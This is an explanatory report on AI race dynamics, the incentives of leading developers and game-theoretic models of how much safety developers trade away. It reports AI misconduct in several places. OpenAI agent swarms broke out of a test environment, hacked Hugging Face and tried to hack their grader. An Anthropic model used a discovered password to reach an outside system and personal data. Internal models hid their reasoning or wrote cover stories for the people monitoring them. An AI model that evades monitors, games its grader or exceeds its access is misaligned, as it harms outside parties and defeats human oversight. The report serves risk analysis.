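# Whether the Leading AI Developers Will Be the First to Build Dangerously Powerful Systems, and How Their Incentives Bear on It

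## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and people who run or work at several of them warn publicly that such systems could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a letter to investors in which the founders of Anthropic, which makes Claude, describe their company as an attempt to "help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". The two companies now compete to build the next, stronger model. The question is whether companies like these will be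 the first to build the kind of system they warn about, and how far their incentives push them towards it.

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Nolan also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly at full speed for much longer. (Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend.) Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* collects his remarks and several similar ones.

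A stock filing is weak evidence of what a company's leaders believe. Companies must disclose risks by law, and their lawyers tend to list many because an undisclosed risk can bring a lawsuit. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing, against 38 in a SpaceX filing of more than 250 pages. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that existential risk appeared only briefly in the filing and that the company was trying to sound as normal as it could. Statements that staff make in their own names are better evidence. Axios reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic because he thought it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed publicly while still working there. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said of Anthropic,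 "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

A person can hold these beliefs and still build the systems without contradiction if not building them looks worse. Amodei takes this position in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that abstaining would either deprive humanity of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers, while building too fast would be reckless, so Anthropic looked for a middle way. The political commentator Dave Karpf accepts part of this argument but distrusts its conclusion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Amodei runs the company that is winning the race and called for a slowdown while it was preparing to sell shares. Karpf may be right about the incentives even if Amodei is sincere.

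### The leading developers in December 2026

A *leading developer* is a company whose AI models are among the most capable at a given time. In December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (the maker of Gemini) clearly qualify. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, is close enough behind them to include. Meta also competes, as do Chinese companies that publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

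| Developer | Legal form | Main owners | Who chooses the directors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Private public benefit corporation | Microsoft about 27%, OpenAI Foundation 26%, staff and other investors 47% (October 2025) | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, on the stock market since November 2026 | Co-founders, staff, public shareholders, Amazon and Google | An independent trust chooses a majority; the co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote on the others |
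| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a stock-market company | Alphabet | Alphabet's shareholders elect Alphabet's board |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, on the stock market since June 2026 | SpaceX | SpaceX's shareholders elect SpaceX's board |

OpenAI's ownership percentages have changed since October 2025. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new money from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, at a valuation of $730 billion before the investment. If the Foundation bought none of the new shares and nothing else changed, its stake would have fallen from 26% to a little under 23%. For Anthropic, Fortune (2026) put Google's stake before its listing at roughly 14% and estimated Amazon's in the mid-to-high teens. xAI merged with SpaceX in February, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and SpaceX went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq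 trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

The owners overlap a good deal. Amazon and Microsoft have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. When Anthropic went public, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and four other firms bought a further $26 billion of its shares in a private sale (Anthropic, 2026). An investor with money in two rivals has, in principle, less reason to want them to race each other, but these investors have little formal power to stop it. The shares in the private sale carry no votes except where the law requires them, and OpenAI's investors do not appoint its directors.

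### Three meanings of "first"

People who ask which company will be first to build a dangerously powerful system can mean three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A *dangerous capability* is an ability that could contribute to mass harm, such as advanced hacking, help with biological weapons, or escape from human control. A company can be the first to have one and keep it for months in an *internal model*, which it runs and uses but has not released. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic revealed in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On the public record, then, a leading developer was the first to have a dangerous capability in hacking. It is still unclear whether a leading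 developer will also be the first to have the capabilities that people fear most.

A company can be first to *release* the capability, which gives it to customers, including any criminals among them. If the company that had it first holds it back, a follower with fewer scruples or a weaker market position may release it first. Releasing an open-weight model is the hardest case because the developer cannot recall the copies.

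Or a company can be first to *cause serious harm*. This depends on much more than the system's ability, including how many people use it and for what, how well the developer guards it against theft, and what it does when nobody is watching. A system can cause harm before it is released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had broken out of a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies.

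A technical lead bears most directly on who will have a capability first. Even then, the leading developer may not be first, because a small team could build a specialised system that is dangerous in biology without being especially good at anything else. Critics of the leading developers tend to point to what those companies have, while defenders tend to answer with what the companies have released and how much damage it did, so the two sides are partly arguing about different events.

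### What makes a system dangerously powerful

A system's abilities alone do not determine how dangerous it is. A model that can find a hidden flaw in a bank's software is equally useful to the bank and to a thief, and which of them benefits depends on who can use the model, what requests it refuses and how fast the bank repairs the flaw. This point is central to Amodei's (2026) case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that whether people can misuse a system depends on the safeguards its developers install and how they test them. Whether humans lose control of it depends on how carefully the developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the picture of AI development as rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

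A *dangerously powerful* system is one with a dangerous capability that its safeguards cannot reliably contain. Two developers could have equally capable models, only one of which is dangerously powerful, because their safeguards differ.

Under this definition, a company can lead in ability and still be safe, which favors the developers. But safeguards can become less effective as ability grows. Anthropic told investors, in passages Nolan quotes, that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". If that continues, a safeguard that contains this year's model may fail on next year's, and a developer would have to improve its safeguards just to stay as safe as it was. Even a careful developer also needs safety methods that work, and Pachocki and Hubinger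 both say that these do not exist for much stronger systems.

### Externalities, races and self-improvement

An *externality* is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who had no part in making it. The usual example is a factory whose owner sells the goods while the neighbours breathe the smoke. The *hazard externality* is the part of the risk from a developer's speed that falls on others, so the developer has no financial reason to take it into account.

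Suppose, for illustration, that moving faster adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $20 trillion. The expected cost is $20 billion, but shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports a recent valuation of a leading developer, and at that valuation the owners' expected loss is at most $1.25 billion. Other people bear the rest, at least $18.75 billion. If the extra speed earns the owners $5 billion, they come out ahead while everyone else is worse off. In general, if *p* is the added probability of a disaster, *H* is the harm, *V* is the value of the company, and *H* is larger than *V*, the hazard externality is at least *p*(*H* − *V*).

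Insurance often narrows such a gap because insurers charge for the risk in advance, but it may not do so here. Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

The benefits of AI also spill over to people outside the company. If AI cures diseases, most of the gain goes to patients rather than shareholders, so a company guided only by its finances might also undervalue going faster. In the very worst outcomes, the executives die along with everyone else, which gives them a reason for care beyond the company's finances, though each has only one life at stake in a decision that puts billions at risk.

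Competition makes the problem worse. A *race to the bottom* is competition in which each company gives up something, in this case caution, because rivals who give it up first would gain at its expense. All of them can end up worse off than if all had kept it. Axios compares the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game theory example in which two people each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies made the same point about their own employers in a 2026 petition, writing that no single company can ease off alone under "intense competitive pressure".

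In this report, *racing* means developing AI as fast as a developer can, whatever the state of safety work. *Pacing* means limiting capability growth so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development altogether. Anthropic has hoped for a *race to the top*, its name for competition in which a developer's safety practices push its rivals to match them.

Timing also matters because of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their more capable successors. This has at least partly begun. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code, and OpenAI has said that it reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The 80% figure overstates how much of the research AI has taken over, because writing code is a lesser task than deciding what to investigate. Still, Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's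 filing as making this loop the core of its business plan, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to close the loop. The models that do this work may be internal ones, which outsiders cannot examine without the developer's permission.

### Public benefit and nonprofit control

Directors of an ordinary American company answer mainly to its shareholders. A *public benefit corporation* is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must weigh the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". As the filing describes it, this duty does not fix how much each interest should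 count or put safety ahead of profit.

*Nonprofit control* is an arrangement in which a body with no owners entitled to profit chooses or can remove a company's directors. This control is separate from ownership. The OpenAI Foundation held about a quarter of OpenAI's shares in October 2025, yet it appoints every director and can replace any of them at any time. At Anthropic, the *Long-Term Benefit Trust* has a similar role. Its trustees have no financial stake and elect a majority of the board. The Foundation does have a large stake, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives its value at the end of 2025. A nonprofit can therefore lose a great deal when the company it oversees slows down, even though it has no shareholders to enrich.

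### The four links

Whether a leading developer is the first to do serious harm depends on four conditions, and the absence of any one of them could prevent it.

A company in the strongest technical position, with the best models, the most computing power and AI systems that speed up its own research, will probably develop new capabilities before anyone else, whether or not it was looking for them. If others could overtake the leaders by a different route, the leaders' conduct would matter less than it seems to.

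Companies also compete for revenue, investment, talented staff, and influence over the rules governments write. These rewards determine how much risk a company will accept to stay ahead. Governments can change these incentives more easily than the others, by requiring caution from all competitors at once.

The reasons developers give themselves are harder to judge. The most important is the *replacement argument*, the claim that refusing to build a dangerous system prevents nothing because someone else, perhaps less careful, would build it. Governments use it too. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said of a pause in AI development, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The claim may well be true, but a company that wanted to go ahead would also wish to believe it. That leaves it open to *self-justification*, which means accepting a reason because it permits what one already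 wants to do, not because the evidence supports it. People can make the same argument on either basis, so the test has to be whether they would notice, and act, if the facts changed.

The last party to consider is whoever has the power to say no. At OpenAI, a safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model, though Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* notes that the boards of the nonprofit and the company had almost the same members. The power to stop a release also does not, by itself, stop a model that is already running inside the company. Someone has to know there is a reason to object, have the authority to do so, and be willing to use that authority against colleagues who may have billions of dollars at stake.

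## Why the most capable developers are likely to get there first

The case for expecting a leading developer to be first is a short argument:

1. The abilities that could contribute to mass harm mostly come with general ability. A model that reasons and writes software better also hacks better.
2. Building the most able models takes computing power, skilled researchers and data that few organisations have.
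3. The organisations that have them run their best models internally before anyone else can use them.
4. So a leading developer will usually be the first to have each new dangerous capability, and will have it before the public knows.

The argument does not depend on anyone being careless or greedy. A company that wanted only to cure diseases would still acquire the same hacking ability if it built the strongest model. The argument also does not establish who will release the capability first or do harm with it.

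### Danger as a by-product of general ability

Hacking is the clearest case, because training a model to program well also trains it for much of an attacker's work. An engineer who repairs a security flaw has to find it and work out how an attacker would reach it. Developers have strong commercial reasons to train these skills, and a company could hardly stay in the market for AI coding if it kept its models bad at finding bugs. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has 54% of the business market for AI coding and more than $2.5 billion a year in recurring revenue.

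Escape from human control also seems to become easier as models improve, partly because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches to a task and receives a reward when it passes a test. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes this method as a main source of recent gains, but says that more capable models also get better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting around safety rules. How easily a model could escape control therefore depends on the training method as well as on its capability, and a developer that learned to reward honest work more accurately could in principle build a stronger model that was easier to control.

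The argument is weakest for biology. A general model can explain a procedure, but anyone who wants to make a weapon still needs materials, a laboratory and hands-on skill. And a small team might build a specialised system, trained on genetic sequences, that would depend little on general ability.

### What it costs to stay in front

Anthropic's accounts suggest how much it costs to compete at the frontier. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by early November 2026 the company had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure and payable over about two decades. That is roughly thirteen times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. It still ran short of computing power, and in the third quarter alone it used $5 billion worth under short-term deals, which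 cost much more than long-term contracts.

Few newcomers can spend on that scale. The Information reported in June that Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that wants AI to build a system as smart as "50,000 PhDs", had raised $650 million. That would have covered Anthropic's short-term computing bill for about twelve days.

Money is not a permanent barrier, though, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. Suppose the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves every six months. A company with one eighth of the leader's computing power would then reach the leader's present level in 18 months without buying another chip. The leader would have advanced by then, but systems at the older level would still be dangerous.

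Researchers can also leave and take what they know with them. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and within five years their company was competing with it for the lead. Data may be the weakest barrier. Much training text is public, and once a leader sells access to a model, rivals can train on the model's answers. They can't do this while the developer keeps the model internal.

Spending on this scale can also hurt the company doing it. Mills (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic had previously underestimated how much computing power it needed, and that overestimating demand could leave it paying for unused machines. Its customers can cut their usage fairly quickly, but some of its contracts require minimum payments. The present leaders may therefore lose their places, but the argument still holds if whoever replaces them is also one of a few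 very well-funded organisations.

### Models that only their makers can use

More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Mills for a report that Axios published on November 24, 2026. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. They also said that the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests.

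The sources also said that researchers had lost a safety method they relied on. Developers used to have a model write out its reasoning step by step so that a person or another program could catch a dangerous plan before the model acted on it. The most advanced internal models now show less of their reasoning, and the sources said that some hide it entirely or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

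Employees disagree about what to do. Some think the problem is fixable, some want the companies to stop training new models, and others want the companies to keep their strongest models internal and sell only products built on them. Several of those who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profit over safety or no longer understood how serious the risks were.

In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and pointed to a recent delay in training a model while it improved security.

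The article's sources are all anonymous, but there is good independent evidence of a gap between internal and public models. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, produced with an unreleased research version of Claude, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. The article's claims about containment are harder to check because it gives no test results and doesn't link the claims to a particular model. However, neither company denied them, and unreleased models caused the worst public incident of the year.

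Anthropic's reply also points to a difficulty with holding models back. Doing so protects the public from misuse, but it lengthens the time in which only the developer has the capability, and it does not reduce the risk of accidents inside the company.

### Who crossed which line, and when

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a policy that promises stricter safeguards for models that reach certain capability thresholds. Anthropic first applied its AI Safety Level 3, which is meant to limit help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI first treated a product as having "High" capability in biology with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

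| Date | Developer | What happened | Who followed, and when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | First model under stricter safeguards against help with biological weapons | OpenAI, about eight weeks later |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | First model that OpenAI treats as "High" in cybersecurity | Anthropic withheld a model over its hacking ability about two months later |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, restricted to selected organisations | Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June |
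| July 2026 | OpenAI | Agents running on unreleased models hack Hugging Face and others | By September, Anthropic had disclosed that four of its models entered real systems |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Concludes that it has met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress | OpenAI reports an "automated research intern", a different measure |
| December 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Each finds weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet | They found them separately and announced them together |

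The first two rows record when a company made a declaration, which may not be when its model became dangerous. In all three cases the company acted as a precaution because it could not rule out that its model had reached the threshold. A cautious developer will therefore tend to appear earlier in such a table than a less cautious rival with an equally able model, and a developer that publishes no thresholds will not appear at all. The November 2026 row is also a company's declaration. The rows for April, July and December 2026 are better evidence because they record what models did.

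Anthropic's Mythos Preview shows that a developer can have a capability well before others. Scientific American reported that Anthropic declined to release the model publicly, citing its skill with software flaws. The company instead gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The advance in exploitation still matters because an attacker has to both find and exploit a flaw.

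The restriction lasted about two months. In June 2026 Anthropic, which had imposed it, became the first company to put a Mythos-class model on general sale. The model, Claude Fable 5, had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Whether the release was reckless depends on how well those safeguards work and how much software the selected organisations repaired during the restriction.

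In the July 2026 incident, a swarm of agents run by OpenAI, many copies of an AI system working together, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. No outside attacker was involved. Amodei writes that the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The swarm also tried to hack the "grader", the program that scored its work. Reinforcement learning can encourage this kind of cheating.

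Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei argues that people should take little comfort from this, because the agents' limited ability, rather than good conduct, kept the damage small. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned swarm could hijack a large share of the internet's computers to form a botnet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He runs a competitor of OpenAI and was arguing for a slowdown, so readers may discount the forecast somewhat. But he refuses to treat the incident as one company's failure, and says similar though less severe ones have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

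Anthropic told investors about its own cases, including one in which, according to Mills, a model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access to an outside system. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that its models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight. That distinguishes its cases from the Hugging Face attack, though the difference may not have mattered much to the system's owner.

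On December 5, 2026, the two companies announced the cryptographic weaknesses, which each had found separately while testing unreleased models, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They told the US government first, withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms, and said that the public faced no immediate threat. Their separate discoveries suggest that two or three developers may often reach such a capability within weeks of each other. A company that kept such a finding secret could not assume that no one else knew.

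### Self-improvement as a goal

Leading developers are deliberately pursuing recursive self-improvement and have said so, whereas nobody at OpenAI set out to build a model that would hack Hugging Face. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set a goal of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI has since reported reaching the first goal. In spring 2026 it sponsored a conference on self-improvement in San Francisco, which, according to The Information, attracted researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

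Anthropic has published more about its own progress, usually with a warning. In May its co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A month later, the company disclosed that Claude wrote over 80% of its code, published a post on self-improvement, and said it would bring together policymakers, researchers and civil society to discuss it. Nolan (2026) quotes the post as saying, "People outside AI companies should be involved in this deliberation."

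*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's share prospectus, in which the warnings about faster AI development grew more serious each time. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently meet" a safety threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. On November 10, it said that it had met the threshold.

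The threshold has three conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the normal rate. It must be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from AI doing research or engineering, rather than from more staff or computing power. And the trend must seem likely to produce still greater acceleration if it continues. The test is demanding because doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double the rate at which models improve.

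Anthropic based its determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published a document stating that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Under the policy, a model can also meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and the company said that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to that.

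METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, read an unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report, and its findings support the view that the company was close to the threshold. Anthropic wrote that the acceleration was less than twofold, and METR calculated from the report's figures that it was 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations thought it more likely that it had not. The figure covers acceleration from all causes. Anthropic was fairly confident that the speed-up in 2025 came mainly from things other than AI, but believed that its models had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

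Outsiders cannot examine the step from 1.97 to "met" because it depends on forecasts that Anthropic has not published. The company said it had redacted material that could "accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate reason for secrecy, though any company protecting its lead would give the same one.

Mowshowitz paraphrases Anthropic's filing to mean that the company would lose to its rivals without self-improvement, but the passages that reporters have published are milder. According to Mills, Anthropic acknowledged that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier intelligence. It also warned that capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures. Mowshowitz's reading is a fair inference if one assumes that rivals will use AI to improve their models faster than people could. A company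 that declined to do the same could not then keep the best models for long, and Anthropic's business depends on having them.

IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reports, in Chinese, that in the November 2 version Anthropic wrote that it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself, without effective human oversight, even if that became technically possible. The company was considering a policy change to keep such development under human control. But it also warned investors, in a passage that Nolan quotes, that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A misaligned model could therefore undermine the research meant to detect it. People can also remain formally in charge of a process that they no longer follow in detail.

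Some researchers think all this is largely salesmanship. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". Scientific American, which quoted him, pointed out that Anthropic proposed a pause in June, days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares. Investors like to hear that a company's product will soon improve itself, but a company that misleads them in a prospectus can be sued, and METR, which had no shares to sell, came to nearly the number the threshold requires.

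If the acceleration is real, it strengthens the argument that the leaders will get there first. Over the next year, a leader whose rate of progress has doubled would make 24 months of progress at the old rate. A follower that starts seven months behind and hasn't sped up would make 12, so the gap would grow from 7 months of progress to 19. The follower may speed up too. Amodei believes self-improvement is beginning across the industry, in which case the leaders would pull away from companies without strong models of their own but not from each other.

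### How far behind the others are

Other developers have usually trailed the leaders by months. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had been seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and still some months behind the strongest models on sale. PitchBook puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, at six to twelve months. Taken literally, that leaves between a quarter and a half of a lead after a year.

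These are rough guides to danger. Developers can train a model to do well on familiar tests, so a follower that matches the leader's scores may still be worse at long, unsupervised tasks, which matter most in a cyberattack. PitchBook was also judging how durable Anthropic's sales were, and concluded that because switching is costly, customers stay longer than a technical lead lasts. A leader therefore keeps earning revenue after rivals catch up with one model, and that revenue pays for the next.

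Estimates based on released models also leave out the time a developer has a model before releasing it. That time has to be added to the lag between releases to measure the lead in capability. Anthropic had Mythos Preview by April 2026 and released a model of the same class for general sale in June. If the seven-month average lag held, a Chinese equivalent would appear around January 2027, at least nine months after Anthropic first had the capability. Defenders could repair some software in that time, but the gap is too short to treat the danger as one company's problem.

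### Who else could do the first serious harm

The strongest objection is that even though leading developers will have each capability first, we can't infer from this who will do harm. A leading developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse and withdraw a model that misbehaves. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so an open-weight equivalent of last year's best model might be dangerously powerful even though the original was not.

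Criminals do not have to wait for such a copy. Nolan quotes Anthropic telling investors that "bad actors have already conducted high-profile cyberattacks" with AI, using it to discover flaws, generate malicious software and evade detection. If the first disaster comes from misuse of a model on sale, a leading developer will have supplied the model and someone else will have decided to do harm with it. The developer's critics and defenders will then disagree, with some justification on each side, about who was first to cause the disaster.

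Someone who stole a leading developer's system could have its capabilities without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic evidently takes this risk seriously. According to Zinner, its policy calls for recording critical development work and using AI to look for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by insiders, including "AI systems themselves". A successful theft would cut the follower's lag from months to almost nothing. The leader would still have built the capability first, and building it would have been enough for others to get it.

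A government could reach the frontier in secret. States can spend on the scale of the leading companies and compel cooperation in ways a company cannot. Nolan reports that Anthropic's filing lists nationalisation among its risks, so a state programme might begin by taking over a leading developer. There is no public evidence that any state is ahead of the companies, though a well-run secret programme would leave little evidence.

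How much, then, does a head start count for? Suppose that a leading developer has a monthly chance *a* of causing a disaster with some capability, and that everyone else together has a monthly chance *b* once they obtain it, *W* months later. If somebody eventually causes a disaster, the chance that the leader does so first is

1 − *e*^(−*aW*) × *b*/(*a* + *b*).

Suppose the leader gets the capability nine months before anyone else, and that once developers have it, the monthly chance of causing a disaster is 1% for the leader and 5% for the rest combined. The leader then causes the first disaster about 24% of the time, compared with 17% if everyone had obtained the capability together. On these invented numbers, the objection is right that the leader will almost certainly have the capability first but will probably not cause the first disaster.

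Two changes would reverse that or come close. If the leader's internal models were as hard to contain as the people who spoke to Mills believe, its monthly risk might be no lower than everyone else's. With both at 3%, the leader's share would rise to about 62%. If self-improvement stretched the head start from nine months to three years, that alone would raise the leader's share to about 42%, with the monthly risks still at the original 1% and 5%.

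## How competition raises the risk a developer will accept

A leading developer partly chooses its monthly chance of causing a disaster, which the calculation above treated as fixed. It does so when it decides how long to test a model, how much computing power to give its safety researchers, and how soon to train the next system. A developer with no rivals could move as slowly as it thought prudent, but when rivals are close behind, every extra month of testing also shrinks its lead.

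Nobody can directly measure how much extra risk a developer accepts because of competition, since nobody can observe what OpenAI or Anthropic would have done without competitors. Researchers have instead built mathematical models of how developers choose how much risk to accept. These models can't be used to measure how dangerous AI is, but they can show which features of a race lead developers to accept more risk and, for an assumed level of danger, roughly how much more.

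### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a very simple race in which several teams compete to build the same very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which covers its talent, money and equipment, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

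Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe success is as bad for it as a disaster. Two chief executives who are good friends could still have high enmity in this sense if the company that comes second gets almost nothing.

Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by *D*. How safe the leader can afford to be depends on what the second team would gain by overtaking:

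1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *D*.
2. Winning that way is worth slightly less than *s* − *D* to the second team, because that is the chance that its system works.
3. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it.
4. Overtaking therefore doesn't pay as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *D*, which means that *s* is at most *D*/*e*.

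The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the second team to overtake. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, it chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The second team could then overtake only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.3. It gets the same payoff by doing nothing (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3), so it gains nothing by overtaking.

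In this model, two teams that are exactly level take no precautions at all, and disaster is certain. That result is too extreme to believe, and it comes from assuming that the smallest advantage in score decides the race. It is more plausible that teams take fewer precautions the closer they are, which is uncomfortable given how close Anthropic and OpenAI are.

Armstrong and colleagues also averaged the risk over races in which each team draws its capability at random between 0 and some maximum. With a maximum of 1 and enmity of 1, their formula gives a 67% chance of disaster for two teams and 83% for five. Halving enmity lowers the two-team risk to 42%. The two-team risk at full enmity also falls, from 67% to 50%, if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, because a team then can't tell whether cutting its safety a little would change who wins. This complicates the case for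 developers publishing more about their models, since rivals can also read the information that regulators and the public need.

Enmity is probably easier to change than capability, because it depends partly on how the winner divides the prize. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added to the model a pledge to give away a fixed share of any enormous profits from winning. If every team valued the causes that receive the money as highly as its own success, a pledge of half the prize would halve effective enmity and raise the leader's safety level in the example above from 0.3 to 0.6. Bova and colleagues found that companies often gain from signing, and gain most when the race is most dangerous, since a smaller prize is worth more to them than a larger one they may not survive to collect. The pledge's weak point is enforcement, because a company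 that won on this scale might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it.

### How months become risk

The 2013 model does not include time. A team picks a safety level, the race happens, and the outcome follows. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the same pressure in months and probabilities.

The model has three developers, which each divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. It covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, each developer gives 50% of its computing power to capability research and 5% to safety research, and the period lasts 18 months. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers decide, and recursive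 self-improvement makes research ten times as productive by the end of the period.

The danger at any moment depends on how capable the models are, how fast they are improving, and how much the developers have learned about safety:

hazard per month = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed of progress] × exp(−*S*)

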